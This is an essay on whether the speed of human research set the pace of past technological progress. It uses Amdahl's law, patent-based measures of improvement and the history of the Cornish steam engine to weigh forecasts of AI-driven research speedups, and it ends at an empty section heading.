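# Historical rates of technological progress and whether human research speed was the bottleneck

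## What it means for human research speed to be a bottleneck

Technological progress, the improvement of tools, machines and methods, comes mostly from research in a broad sense, in which people think of a change, build it, test it, learn from the result and try again. Afterwards somebody has to pay for the finished product, manufacture it and get others to use it. A bottleneck is the input or step that would shorten this whole process most if it were faster. Human thought is one candidate, and it is unusual because until recently nobody could buy a faster version of it. Each generation of engineers has had better instruments and more colleagues than the last, but has thought at the same speed.

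Predictions about how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect technological progress depend on what set the pace of that progress in the past. Machines that think faster should break the historical trend if human thought set the pace, but may not if something else did. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that human thought set the pace for computer chips and that faster engineers would beat the trend human engineers had set. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Blekhman quotes and rejects that forecast in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, arguing that grants, patient recruitment, mouse breeding and ethics approvals set the pace of biomedical research, and that AI currently improves almost none of them.

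### Faster, more and better researchers

Research could speed up because researchers think faster, because there are more of them, or because they are better at choosing promising ideas and so need fewer attempts. Arguments about AI tend not to distinguish these, though *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* does. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) supposes that an AI company replaces each employee with 30 digital copies that think 30 times faster, and multiplies the two numbers to get a 900-fold increase in cognitive labour. That is correct as a count of hours, but an hour from an extra researcher and an hour from a faster one are not interchangeable, because some steps have to wait for others.

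A serial step can't begin without the result of an earlier step, whereas parallel steps can happen at the same time. Yudkowsky describes time, considered as a resource, as "the ability for events to happen one after another". Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, or the transistor before someone had discovered electricity.

The gains in speed can be very large when steps can run in parallel. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius et al., 2025) describes an automated chemistry workflow that handled 16 samples at once and ran 688 experiments in eight days. Doing them by hand, at half a day each, would have taken 344 days. Most of that roughly 40-fold gain came from running samples together and around the clock. If each experiment had depended on the result of the previous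 one, the workflow could have run only one at a time, leaving 15 of its 16 places empty.

Teams of people also have to coordinate. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Brooks's law, a 1975 rule from software engineering that adding people to a late project increases the communication burden with the square of the size of the team. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk to each other, and twenty form 190. The paper contrasts this with Gustafson's law, from 1988, that extra workers can take on more problems in the same time even if they can't finish any one problem sooner. For a whole society, doubling the number of researchers could mean that twice as many fields move forward, each at about the same pace as before.

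Yudkowsky sees some evidence of serial dependence in Intel's hiring. The chipmaker had not doubled its research staff to release new chips twice as fast, which suggests that it expected its most valuable discoveries to build on others not yet made. This inference is a little shaky because Intel was already spending about 17% of its sales revenue on research, and it may also have been waiting for discoveries from outside the company, a possibility Yudkowsky credits to Carl Shulman.

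Faster thought can shorten the thinking steps in a serial chain, which extra people cannot do. Calendar time is ordinary elapsed time, while researcher time is counted in hours of research thought and work. A mind running 50 times faster than a human gets through 50 years of researcher time in one calendar year. But a cell culture that needs a week still needs a calendar week, and the fast mind would wait nearly a year of its own time for it.

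Human research already often takes much longer in calendar time than in working time. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend about six hours on each review in a round. Making one reviewer 50 times faster would save less than six hours. Making every reviewer faster might save weeks, because a paper probably spends most of that time waiting while reviewers do other work. So a delay that seems fixed to the people on one project can still come from how slowly people work elsewhere.

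### Amdahl's law

How much faster thought would help depends on how much of the time goes on thinking. Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967 and originally concerned computers with many processors, puts this into a formula. Set the original length of a project at 1. Let p be the share of that time spent thinking, and s the factor by which thought speeds up. The thinking now takes p/s, everything else still takes 1 − p, and the overall speedup S is the old length divided by the new one:

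S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s becomes, S cannot exceed 1/(1 − p).

| Share of time spent thinking (p) | Speedup if thought is 50 times faster | Limit if thought takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 34 | 100 |

If thinking takes half the time, making it 50 times faster speeds up progress almost as much as making it instant. Raising p, the share of time spent thinking, from 0.5 to 0.9 has a much larger effect than raising s, the speedup in thinking, from 50 to infinity. The argument about history is therefore mostly about how large p was.

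Estimates of p vary widely, partly because people count different things as thought. Blekhman supposes that reading the literature and generating hypotheses take 5% of a project, so doing them 100 times faster would shorten it by less than 5%. Hebenstreit and colleagues count every task as cognitive except carrying out the experiments. They asked eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led, which lasted 72 months on average, and found that cognitive tasks took 73% of the time. Doing those tasks 100 times faster would make the projects about 3.6 times faster. But the 73% includes ethics approval and publication, which involve a lot of waiting, so thinking probably took a good deal less of the time.

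The same paper works through a hypothetical 36-month project, with 24 months of thinking, 9 of laboratory work that robots could speed up, and 3 of biological growth that can't be sped up. If the thinking is 100 times faster, the project takes about 12 months, a threefold gain. If the laboratory work is also 25 times faster, it takes 3.6 months. Biological growth then accounts for 83% of the project's time, up from 8%, and has replaced thinking as the bottleneck.

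Amdahl's law assumes that the work stays the same, but better researchers might change it. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* quotes an argument to this effect from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress. Suppose that researchers spend half their time implementing experiments and that AI does nothing to speed this up. Progress could still more than double if the AI chose much better experiments. For example, if a 12-month project consists of six months choosing experiments and six months running them, choosing instantly leaves six months of work. That is a twofold speedup, the limit under Amdahl's law. If better choices also halve the number of experiments needed, only three months remain and the speedup is fourfold.

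The post objected that AI research involves many different activities, and that good choices in one cannot make up for slowness in all the others. Its follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, withdrew part of this objection after commenters pointed out that the scenario's "superhuman AI researcher" must be able to do every activity involved, including any that would otherwise be the bottleneck. The follow-up still doubted that such a system could get so much more out of a roughly fixed supply of computing power and data.

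When machines speed up some research tasks, the money saved can also be moved to the slower ones. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models a laboratory that divides its budget between people and machines, with tasks that combine as they do in Amdahl's law. If machines take a third of the budget and become infinitely productive, progress becomes 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law alone accounts for a factor of 1.5, and spending the freed third of the budget on the tasks that are still slow accounts for the other factor of 1.5.

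Yudkowsky similarly argues that there is little reason to pay for very fast experiments while human thinking is slow, but strong reason to once thinking is fast, although the new equipment takes time to build. Blekhman describes a startup called Capable that goes from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. The company has its own animal facility, pre-approved protocols and veterinarians on standby, and Blekhman concludes that the speedup came from this laboratory setup, not the AI. That seems right about what directly saved the time, but the example also fits Yudkowsky's argument, since few companies would keep veterinarians on standby if each design took months.

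### What else could have set the pace

Experiments and instruments are the most obvious possible bottlenecks other than human thought. Amodei, who expects a great deal from AI, acknowledges that cells and animals run at a fixed speed and that experiments often have to be done in sequence. Yudkowsky writes that doubling the speed of astronomers would leave them "twice as frustrated about telescope time". Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.

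A lack of strong enough metals or precise enough machine tools can delay a design that is sound on paper. Capital can also be a bottleneck. Jones puts the labour share of research spending at around two thirds in American and OECD figures, which leaves a third for equipment, buildings and materials, and building a factory for the finished product may cost far more than the research did. Tests on people also have a minimum duration. One of the researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted had studied an effect three months after treatment, a wait that greater intelligence could not have shortened.

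*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) accepts much of the objection that fast thinkers could reason their way around such obstacles. AI should also make it easier to choose among experiments and check results, because both involve reasoning. But some tasks need something that inference cannot supply: "An unmade measurement is unavailable to a model."

Prerequisites from other fields are harder to classify. A technology may wait decades for a discovery in chemistry or physics, and although its own engineers could not have shortened the wait by thinking faster, the chemists or physicists might have. Amodei's example is CRISPR, a bacterial immune mechanism that biologists now use to edit genes. Scientists had known of it since the 1980s, but Amodei says it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could be used for general gene editing. He takes this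 as a sign that ingenuity was scarce. However, researchers spent some of those years on laboratory work to find out what the mechanism did in bacteria, and the idea of using it for gene editing looks more obvious in hindsight.

### Invention and adoption

Adoption is another possible bottleneck, but it comes after invention, which ends when a technology first works in practice. The adoption lag is the time from first practical use to widespread use, and it can be long even when the invention was quick.

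Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, uses commercial aviation as an example. AI can help design a better wing, but manufacturers still have to build prototypes, run thousands of hours of physical tests, satisfy regulators and set up production lines. Airlines then have to retrain pilots and replace fleets worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Duraisamy guesses that AI could address perhaps 30% of what holds aviation back, which by Amdahl's law would limit the overall speedup to about 1.4 times. That guess combines obstacles to invention, such as prototypes and tests, with obstacles to adoption, such as retraining and fleet replacement. The share AI could address may differ between the two, so forecasting when a better aircraft will first fly requires a separate estimate from forecasting when most passengers will travel in one.

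Adoption of computers was plainly slow. Firms were investing heavily in them by the 1980s, but, as Blekhman recounts, productivity gains arrived only in the late 1990s, after organisations had rearranged their work around the machines. Faster computer science research would not have sped up the retraining of office staff. Still, invention and adoption overlap. Early versions of a technology are often expensive and unreliable, and buyers wait for improvements that only more research can bring. A good deal of invention may therefore still be going on during a long adoption lag.

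### How to test the claim in a given case

The claim that human research speed was the bottleneck for a particular technology can be divided into three questions: what took the time, what happened when research effort (the amount of research work done in a period) changed, and what would have changed if researchers had thought faster and nothing else had been different.

Yudkowsky suggests answering the first question by checking whether research facilities run at night. Observatories and particle accelerators schedule every minute of apparatus time, so the apparatus must be scarce. Most laboratories close so that their researchers can sleep, which suggests that the researchers are scarce. The check can mislead because incubators and clinical trials keep running after researchers go home. It also shows only that the instruments have spare time, not that thinking takes up the rest of the research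 time.

Jones suggests looking for cases where one research task became vastly faster and checking whether the field sped up with it. Inverting the matrix for a large statistical regression by hand would take an economist a lifetime, and a computer does it in a minute. Economics has not sped up by anything close to that factor. Arithmetic was evidently not the bottleneck, but thought as a whole could still have been, because choosing the question and interpreting the answer remained as slow as before.

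The second question has the best records, because companies and governments have often multiplied their research staff and budgets. But those records mostly cover increases in the number of researchers, and if the work was largely serial, adding researchers may have achieved little where faster researchers would have achieved a lot. If a tenfold increase in staff barely advanced a technology, that is evidence that the number of researchers was not the bottleneck, but their speed still could have been. No historical case varies the speed of thought itself, so answering the third question for older technologies requires estimating p from what is known about how the years were spent. Mathematics and AI research are now the exceptions, because machines already do part of the thinking in both.

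## How the pace of technological improvement is measured

Engineers and economists use the phrase "cycle time" for three things. Generation time is the time between one generation of a technology and the next. The test cycle is the time needed to design, build and test one version and learn from the result. Many test cycles usually fit into one generation, so a field can shorten its generations either by testing faster or by needing fewer tests. Technology cycle time (TCT) is the median age of the patents that a patent cites. Researchers use it as a sign of how fast a field replaces its inventions.

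The length of the test cycle bears most directly on whether human research speed was the bottleneck, because it includes time spent thinking as well as building and testing. But companies rarely publish this figure, whereas patents are public, dated and numerous. Most comparisons of the pace of improvement across many technologies therefore rely on patents, product performance records, or both.

### Technology cycle time

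The idea behind TCT comes from Robert Ayres, a physicist and economist who described technological progress as a sequence of substitutions, in which one combination of parts and methods gives way to a better one. A technology progresses faster when these substitutions follow each other more quickly. *Measuring the Pace of Technological Progress* (Kayal, 1999) argues that the age of cited patents can measure this pace. The older the inventions that inventors in a field are mostly improving on, the longer those inventions have gone without being replaced, and the less often new generations must be arriving.

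The front page of a US patent lists the earlier patents on which the invention builds. Narin and Olivastro (1993), in *Patent Citation Cycles*, define a patent's cycle time as the median age of these earlier patents. One example is an IBM patent on testing memory chips, issued in December 1987. It cites six patents, dated November 1976, January 1977, November 1983, February 1984, February 1985 and March 1985, so its cycle time is about four years. The mean age would be nearly six years, because the two patents from the 1970s pull it up. Across 1,100 companies and organisations, cycle times were shortest in communications and electronics, at five to seven years, and longest in older fields such as metals and shipbuilding, at 12 to 15 years.

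Kayal identified about 62,200 semiconductor patents and 3,931 superconductor patents from 1969 to 1994, and used those from 1974 onwards. For American semiconductor patents, the technology cycle time (TCT) rose from 4.8 years in 1979 to 6.4 in 1984, and was about 5.3 in the early 1990s. Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, offered a better test of the measure because specialists agreed that the field had been slowing down until 1986, then sped up abruptly when physicists discovered materials that superconduct at much higher temperatures. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Technology Cycle Time Indicator*, Kayal and Waters (1999) found that the field's TCT rose until 1987 and fell afterwards. The change appeared in the TCT a year before it appeared in the number of patents.

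For the new high-temperature superconductors, Kayal found that the TCT fell from 10.2 years in 1989 to 3.9 in 1994. For the older low-temperature superconductors, it stayed between 6.6 and 7.9 years until 1993, then dropped to 5.0. The fall in the high-temperature figures fits the specialists' account, but it was probably due in part to the field being new. In 1989 there were few high-temperature patents to cite, so inventors had to cite older work from elsewhere. As the field built up patents, the median age of those cited would have fallen even if each improvement took as long as the one before. The 1988 value was only 1.8 years, which suggests that the early figures were also unstable.

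TCT depends on habits that have little to do with technical progress. Patent examiners add some of the citations and approve the rest, so the citations partly reflect what examiners know. Patent law changes, and inventors in some fields routinely cite the same few patents. Narin and Olivastro found that Japanese inventions had cycle times six months to a year shorter than American ones in the same technologies, and that American inventions had a similar lead over European ones. They took this partly as a sign of how quickly companies brought products to market, but different citing habits could produce the same gap. Many inventions are also never patented, and the share that are varies between industries.

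A more basic problem is that citation age doesn't measure the size of an advance. A patent that makes a two-year-old design 1% better counts the same as one that makes it twice as good.

### Improvement rates and doubling times

Improvement rates measure the size of the advances directly. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, describe the method. The researcher chooses a measure of performance that matters to buyers, usually per unit of cost, volume or mass, such as watts per dollar for solar panels. The next step is to collect values from many years and fit an exponential curve:

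q(t) = q₀ e^(k(t − t₀))

The improvement rate k is defined by the equation q(t) = q₀e^{k(t − t₀)}, where q₀ is performance in a starting year t₀ and q(t) is performance in year t. On a graph with a logarithmic scale for performance, this curve is a straight line with slope k. Magee, Basnet and colleagues at MIT compiled performance records for 28 technologies in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (2014) and found improvement rates from about 3% to 65% a year.

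These are continuous rates, meaning that the improvement compounds at every moment, like continuously compounded interest. An annual rate r compounds once a year, and the two are related by 1 + r = e^k. The doubling time T, the time a technology takes to become twice as good on the chosen measure, is:

T = ln 2 / k for a continuous rate, or T = ln 2 / ln(1 + r) for an annual rate

ln 2 is about 0.693. At 3% a year the two formulas give almost the same answer, about 23 years. At 65% they differ noticeably, with a doubling time of 1.07 years if the rate is continuous and 1.38 years if it is annual.

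Long performance records exist for only about 30 technologies, which account for less than 15% of US patents. Triulzi and Magee (2020) published these records in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) used them to estimate rates for almost all other technologies in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*. They sorted 97% of the US patents granted from 1976 to 2015 into 1,757 technologies and calculated the average centrality of each technology's patents in the citation network. A patent is central if it lies on many of the citation paths that connect other patents. Among the 30 measured technologies, those with more central patents improved faster, so they fitted a formula to this relationship and used it to estimate rates for the others. A rise of 0.1 in average centrality, on a scale from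 0 to 1, multiplies the estimated rate by about 1.9.

The estimates average 19% a year, a doubling every 3.6 years, but most technologies improve more slowly. More than 60% improve at less than 12.5% a year, taking over five and a half years to double. Only 201 of the 1,757 improve faster than the 36.5% a year of integrated circuits, and many of those involve software or telecommunications. Singh and colleagues give their rates as percentages per annum, but these are also continuously compounded.

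| Technology | Continuous rate | Equivalent annual rise | Doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest of the 28 MIT technologies | 3% | 3% | 23 years | Measured |
| Pharmaceuticals | 7.1% | 7.4% | 9.8 years | Estimated |
| Electric motors and engines | 8.8% | 9.2% | 7.9 years | Estimated |
| Internal combustion engines | 14.0% | 15% | 5.0 years | Estimated |
| Semiconductor devices | 42.6% | 53% | 1.6 years | Estimated |
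| Fastest of the 28 MIT technologies | 65% | 92% | 1.1 years | Measured |
| Network management software | 228.8% | 886% | 3.6 months | Estimated |

The estimate in the last row goes far beyond the evidence. It would mean that network management software became almost ten times better every year. The fastest of the 28 MIT technologies improved at 65% a year, and hardly anyone has measured the performance of software over long periods. The estimate is some reason to think that this software improves quickly, but the exact rate is unreliable.

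Improvement rates can also be used to test the idea behind TCT. Benson and Magee found a correlation of −0.59 between the 28 measured rates and the average age of the patents cited by each technology's patents, which is close to TCT but uses the mean instead of the median. Technologies that build on newer patents tend to improve faster, but citation age accounts for only about a third of the variation in rates. The two measures give different results for drugs. Narin and Olivastro ranked drugs and medicines near electronics, among the product groups with the shortest cycle times, yet the estimated improvement rate for pharmaceuticals is a sixth of that for semiconductor devices. Drug companies seem to build on each other's recent patents without the drugs getting much better for their cost.

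### Why some technologies improve faster than others

Economists have found that in many industries, costs fall by a roughly fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. This pattern is called Wright's law, after the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright, who described it for aeroplanes in 1936. One explanation is that changing one part of a machine often forces changes in others. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) turns this explanation into a mathematical model.

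In the model, a technology consists of parts or production steps, each with its own cost. Suppose that one step in a factory is moving boxes across a room, and that somebody proposes replacing the forklift with a conveyor belt. If nothing else depends on the forklift, the factory should switch whenever the belt is cheaper. But if the belt also needs different boxes and a different floor layout, three costs change together, and the switch is worthwhile only if their total falls. The model repeats the following steps many times:

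1. Pick a part at random.
2. Find all the parts that a change to it would affect, including itself. Call their number d.
3. Draw a new cost at random for each of them.
4. Keep the changes if the total cost of those parts has fallen, and otherwise discard them.

Suppose new costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each part currently costs 0.2. With d = 1, a new design has a 20% chance of being cheaper. With d = 2, two random costs must add up to less than 0.4, which has probability 0.4²/2, or 8%. With d = 3, three must add up to less than 0.6, which has probability 0.6³/6, or 3.6%.

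| Parts that change together (d) | Chance of success when each costs 0.2 | Chance of success when each costs 0.1 | Increase in total attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 10 | 2-fold |
| 2 | 1 in 12.5 | 1 in 50 | 4-fold |
| 3 | 1 in 28 | 1 in 222 | 8-fold |

Improvements become rarer as the technology gets better, especially when its parts depend on one another. After many attempts, the cost is proportional to m^(−1/(γd)), where m is the number of attempts, d measures how much the parts depend on one another, and γ is the difficulty of improving a single part, which is 1 in this example. If γd is 3, doubling the number of attempts reduces the cost to 79% of its previous level. That is close to the 80% that studies of Wright's law typically report for each doubling of production.

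In real machines, some parts have many more connections than others. A part can improve through a change to itself or to any other part that affects it, so its progress depends on the easiest of these routes. The part that is hardest to improve, even by its easiest route, eventually accounts for most of the cost and becomes the bottleneck. If there is only one such part, long periods without progress alternate with large jumps, even though engineers try new designs at a steady rate. A long gap between improvements is therefore weak evidence that researchers had stopped working or run out of ideas.

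The model measures progress by the number of attempts, not by years. If engineers could make ten times as many attempts a year, the attempts still needed to reach a given cost would take a tenth of the time. Whether faster thought would allow this depends on how much of each test cycle is spent thinking, which the model does not specify. The model also assumes blind trial and error, although McNerney and colleagues note that an intelligent designer should do better. Good designers can skip unpromising changes and can rearrange a technology so that fewer of its parts depend on one another, which reduces d.

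Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested the prediction about d on 27 technologies. They read 60 patents to find words that inventors use when one part of a design causes trouble for another, chose six, and counted them in each technology's patents. Technologies with fewer such words tended to improve faster, and the correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56. The count is a rough measure of these interactions, since an inventor may write "problem" about something unrelated, such as slow luggage inspection. Still, the result supports the model, and there are physical reasons to expect it. Machines that handle a lot of power produce waste heat and other side effects that spread between parts, while chips process information at such low power that designers can keep their components largely separate.

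Physical scale matters as well. In *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, Basnet and Magee (2016) combine these influences in one equation:

K_J = A_J × K / d_J

K_J is the improvement rate of technology J, K is the growth rate of a pool of ideas that all technologies share, d_J measures the interactions between parts, and A_J measures how strongly performance responds to a change in size. Halving the dimensions of a chip's features gives roughly eight times as much computation per unit of volume. Combustion engines get better as they get larger, and their power per unit of volume rises at most in proportion to their size. Basnet and Magee put A_J three to four times higher for chips than for engines, and chips have improved about seven times faster. Fewer interactions between parts could account for the remaining factor of about two, though a comparison of two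 technologies cannot establish that.

### Effort within a field and ideas from outside

Differences in research effort do not seem to explain much of why some technologies improve faster than others. Benson and Magee used the number of patents in each of their 28 technologies as a stand-in for research effort and found a correlation of only 0.33 with the improvement rate, which was not statistically significant. They also found that about 90% of citations went to patents outside the technology. Basnet and Magee report that Benson and Magee interpreted these findings with the metaphor of a rising sea, in which inventions and scientific discoveries made anywhere become available to every field, and a field's own technical characteristics determine how much it gains from them. Singh and colleagues likewise found that the number of patents explained only about 2% of the variation in their estimated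 rates, and concluded that ideas spilling over from other fields matter more than effort within a field.

The evidence on effort is weaker than these conclusions suggest. With only 28 cases, a correlation of 0.33 is compatible with no relationship or with a fairly strong correlation of around 0.6. A large field may also have more patents because it has more separate problems to solve. The 1,757 estimated rates add little evidence, because they come from citation patterns that the method has already adjusted for the size of each patent's class. The importance of spillovers is also an interpretation. The share of citations going to other fields did not predict faster improvement either, perhaps because that share is high in every field.

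Following the same technology over time gives somewhat better evidence. Woo and Magee (2017), in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, studied 18 products, including refrigerators and personal computers. If competition between companies entering a new market drove improvement, then improvement should have slowed as the market filled up and competition eased. They found no slowdown. This suggests that the rate of improvement did not depend much on market conditions, although research spending may not have fallen when sales growth did.

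Even if effort within one field matters little, effort across all fields could matter a lot. In Basnet and Magee's model, inventors create new ideas by combining existing ones. In the simplest version, each idea is paired with one other per year and a quarter of the pairings produce a new idea, so the pool of ideas grows by 12.5% a year. Basnet and Magee acknowledge that growth would stall if the number of attempted pairings didn't grow with the pool. To support the assumption that it does, they cite the roughly exponential growth of patents, research spending and engineering graduates.

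Hiring more researchers, or making them faster, might therefore achieve little in one field but a lot if done in every field. According to the equation, doubling the growth rate of the shared pool would double the improvement rate of every technology. But inventors can run out of things to combine. In simulations that started with only five basic principles and slowly added new ones from science, the pool repeatedly stalled and grew at about 4% a year instead of 12%. Science in turn depends on instruments that earlier inventions provide, so faster inventors would help only if scientists and their instruments kept up.

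### What calendar time leaves out

All of the measured rates give improvement per unit of calendar time, and all come from periods when humans did the research. The speed of human thought did not vary across these periods, so comparing the rates cannot reveal its effect, even if it was the most important influence on them.

Suppose two technologies both double in performance every two years. In the first, engineers spend nine tenths of the time thinking and one tenth building and testing, and in the second the proportions are reversed. The two could also have the same technology cycle time (TCT). By Amdahl's law, making thought 50 times faster would speed up progress in the first about 8.5 times and in the second only 1.1 times.

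Comparing technologies by accumulated production experience instead of by date gives some idea of how fixed the yearly pace of improvement was. The effects of experience and time usually cannot be separated, because when production grows exponentially, a steady improvement per year looks the same as a steady improvement per doubling of production. Sudden surges in production can make it possible to separate them. Singh and colleagues cite a study of American military products in the Second World War, which found that growing production experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to falling costs. Costs therefore fell faster than they would have at the normal pace of production. Because the extra experience came from making more weapons, the study shows the effect of more practice rather than faster thought.

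In *Order in Innovation*, Ho, Price and colleagues (2023) try to measure progress without using calendar time. They started from the regulatory approvals of eight vaccines and traced citations back through clinical trials, patents and scientific papers, looking for the longest chain in which each document cites the one before it. This gives an approximate order for the serial steps, but it does not show how long each step needed to take, because the years between two linked documents may have been spent thinking, doing laboratory work or waiting for money.

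## From steam to electricity, 1712 to 1930

The steam engine and the electric motor both took decades to transform industry, the steam engine mostly because it needed further invention and the motor mostly because factories were slow to adopt it. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, and engineers were still making large improvements to it in the 1840s. Electric motors could run factory machinery by the 1880s, yet American manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. It helps to measure how fast the machines improved separately from how fast factories made good use of them.

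### How fast the steam engine improved

Newcomen's engine pumped water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder, cold water condensed the steam to create a vacuum, and atmospheric pressure drove the piston in. Heating and cooling the same cylinder on every stroke wasted a lot of coal. This hardly mattered at coal mines, where fuel was cheap, but owners of the copper and tin mines in Cornwall, in south-west England, had to ship their coal from Wales, which made the engine too expensive for most of them.

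Engineers rated an engine by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot on a bushel (84 pounds) of coal. Coal was the largest running cost, so duty is a fair measure of performance per unit of cost. Most of the figures below come from *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001). The doubling times assume continuous growth. For example, the best duty rose from 47 million in 1821 to 100 million in 1844, a rate of ln(100/47)/23, or 3.3% a year, which doubles duty every 21 years.

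| Engine | Approximate date | Duty (millions) | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen | 1712 | 5 | |
| Newcomen, improved by Smeaton | 1772 | 9.45 | 65 years |
| Watt, early | 1777 | 18 | 5 years |
| Watt, mature | 1792 | 26 | 28 years |
| Best Cornish engine | 1821 | 47 | 34 years |
| Best Cornish engine | 1844 | Over 100 | 21 years |

The first figure is an estimate based on Nuvolari's statement that John Smeaton almost doubled earlier results. The dates for James Watt's engines are also rough. Watt's company began building in Cornwall in 1777, and Nuvolari's *Data for engineering design* charts no Watt engine after 1792.

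Duty rose about 20-fold in 132 years, or 2.3% a year. Even the slowest of the 28 modern technologies in the MIT records improved faster, at 3% a year. Assuming a typical heat value for coal, the share of the fuel's energy that the engines turned into useful work rose from about 0.5% to about 10%. The pace was very uneven. Watt's first engines nearly doubled the duty in about five years, while a similar gain had taken 60 years with Newcomen's design.

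### What held back each improvement

The engineer John Smeaton built a small model of a Newcomen engine and varied one part at a time until he found the best combination. Some of the progress since 1712 had come from better manufacturing, which was not available earlier. But Smeaton kept Newcomen's basic design, and somebody could probably have run similar experiments in 1730. The missing input was probably research effort, and cheap coal gave most engine owners little reason to pay for it. Faster engineers would have helped only if someone had set them to work on the problem.

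In 1765, more than 50 years after Newcomen's first engine, Watt had the idea of condensing the steam in a separate vessel so that the main cylinder could stay hot. No missing material or machine explains why nobody had the idea sooner. Watt patented it in 1769, but the first commercial engines did not start work until 1776. One reason was that the piston had to fit its cylinder closely, and existing machines could not bore a large cylinder accurately enough. In 1774 the ironmaster John Wilkinson patented a machine for boring cannon, and a version of it soon produced cylinders that Watt could use. Watt was also short of money and spent much of those years surveying canals. A faster thinker might have had the idea decades earlier, and might even have designed the boring machine, but an ironworks would still have had to build it.

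The next obstacle was Watt's patent, which Parliament had extended to 1800 and which covered any engine with a separate condenser. Watt and his partner, Matthew Boulton, charged Cornish mines a third of the money they saved on fuel compared with a Newcomen engine, and refused to license the invention to engineers who wanted to improve it. In 1781 Jonathan Hornblower developed a compound engine, which gets more work out of the steam by passing it through two cylinders in turn. Boulton and Watt obstructed its development, and in 1799 the courts upheld their patent. Hornblower already had the idea and there were customers in Cornwall, so faster thinking would have made little difference unless it had led to a good engine that the patent didn't cover.

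Nuvolari concludes that the patent did serious harm to innovation, but what happened after it expired only partly supports this. Once mine owners no longer had to make the payments, they neglected their engines for the next 11 years. Inventors were more active, and five of the 14 steam engine patents that Nuvolari lists for Cornish engineers between 1781 and 1847 date from 1802 to 1805. So the patent does seem to have held back new designs, but removing it was not enough to improve the engines in use in the mines.

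One of the new designs used high-pressure steam. Watt's engines ran at close to atmospheric pressure. If an engineer raises the pressure and closes the valve early in the stroke, the steam in the cylinder keeps expanding and does more work from the same amount of coal. But the boiler has to withstand the pressure, and early iron boilers sometimes burst. William Fairbairn, a Lancashire engineer who favoured high pressure, complained of "the fears and prejudices of the manufacturers". The fears had some basis, since the association of steam users he helped found in Manchester in 1855 had the prevention of boiler explosions in its original name. Safer boilers depended on better iron and workmanship, which more research on engine design could not provide.

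### What changed when Cornish mines published their results

In 1811 a group of Cornish mine managers started a monthly report on the county's pumping engines and appointed Joel Lean, a respected colleague, to compile it. *Lean's Engine Reporter* gave each engine's duty, its main technical features and how its operators ran it. Around the same time, Richard Trevithick built the first high-pressure engine of the type engineers later called Cornish, and did not patent it.

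Duty then rose quickly. If the best engine of 1811 did no better than Watt's 26 million, the best duty grew between 1811 and 1821 at a rate that would double it in under 12 years, after about two decades of almost no progress. Nuvolari dates the rapid growth to 1811–1846, with diminishing returns afterward.

The reports helped because engineers had no theory that could predict which design would work best. In 1838 G. H. Palmer calculated, from the theory that heat is a fluid, that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. Cornish engines were already well past that, and Palmer concluded that the published figures must break the laws of nature. Cornish engineers instead made small changes and compared the results. A single comparison could take a long time because the engines ran 24 hours a day, many faults appeared only after prolonged use, and a change to one part often required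 changes to others, as in McNerney and colleagues' model of interdependent parts.

Publication let every engineer in the county learn from all the trials at once, a gain from running steps in parallel, but it did not shorten any of the trials or make anyone think faster. Investors had good reason to allow it, because they usually held shares in several mines and profited when engines across the district improved. Engineers also welcomed publication, since mines hired them one engine at a time and a high duty was good advertising. Patenting became unpopular, and Cornwall's share of British steam engine patents fell from 9.4% in the period up to 1812 to 0.9% between 1813 and 1852. When James Sims patented a compound engine in 1841, most mines avoided it, even though the first one had the second-best duty in the reports.

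The reports probably explain only part of the improvement. They started within a dozen years of the end of Watt's patent, at the same time as Trevithick's engine and during an expansion of copper mining. Nuvolari found that progress depended heavily on new investment. Duty rose fastest while the mines were expanding, and average duty slowly declined when the industry shrank after the 1850s. New mines needed new engines, and engineers could try a design change in each one. They could not have tested ideas much faster than mine owners were willing to pay for engines.

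Faster thinkers could still have helped by working out a correct theory of heat sooner. Physicists established one only around 1850, after most of the gain in duty had been made. With such a theory in 1811, engineers would have known that high pressure and long expansion save fuel, and could have skipped many of the trials. They would still have needed to run engines for long periods to find out which valves and beams broke.

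The duty figures also show how far ordinary practice lagged behind the best. The average Cornish engine had a duty of 28 million in 1821 and just over 50 million in 1844, roughly what the best had reached 23 years earlier. This lag existed even though Cornwall was a small district where everyone could read the results every month. Elsewhere in Britain, Watt's low-pressure design remained the usual choice until at least the late 1840s. Coal was cheaper in the northern textile towns, and some engineers there did not believe the Cornish figures. Proposals to publish similar reports for textile mills failed.

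### Why replacing the steam engine gained little

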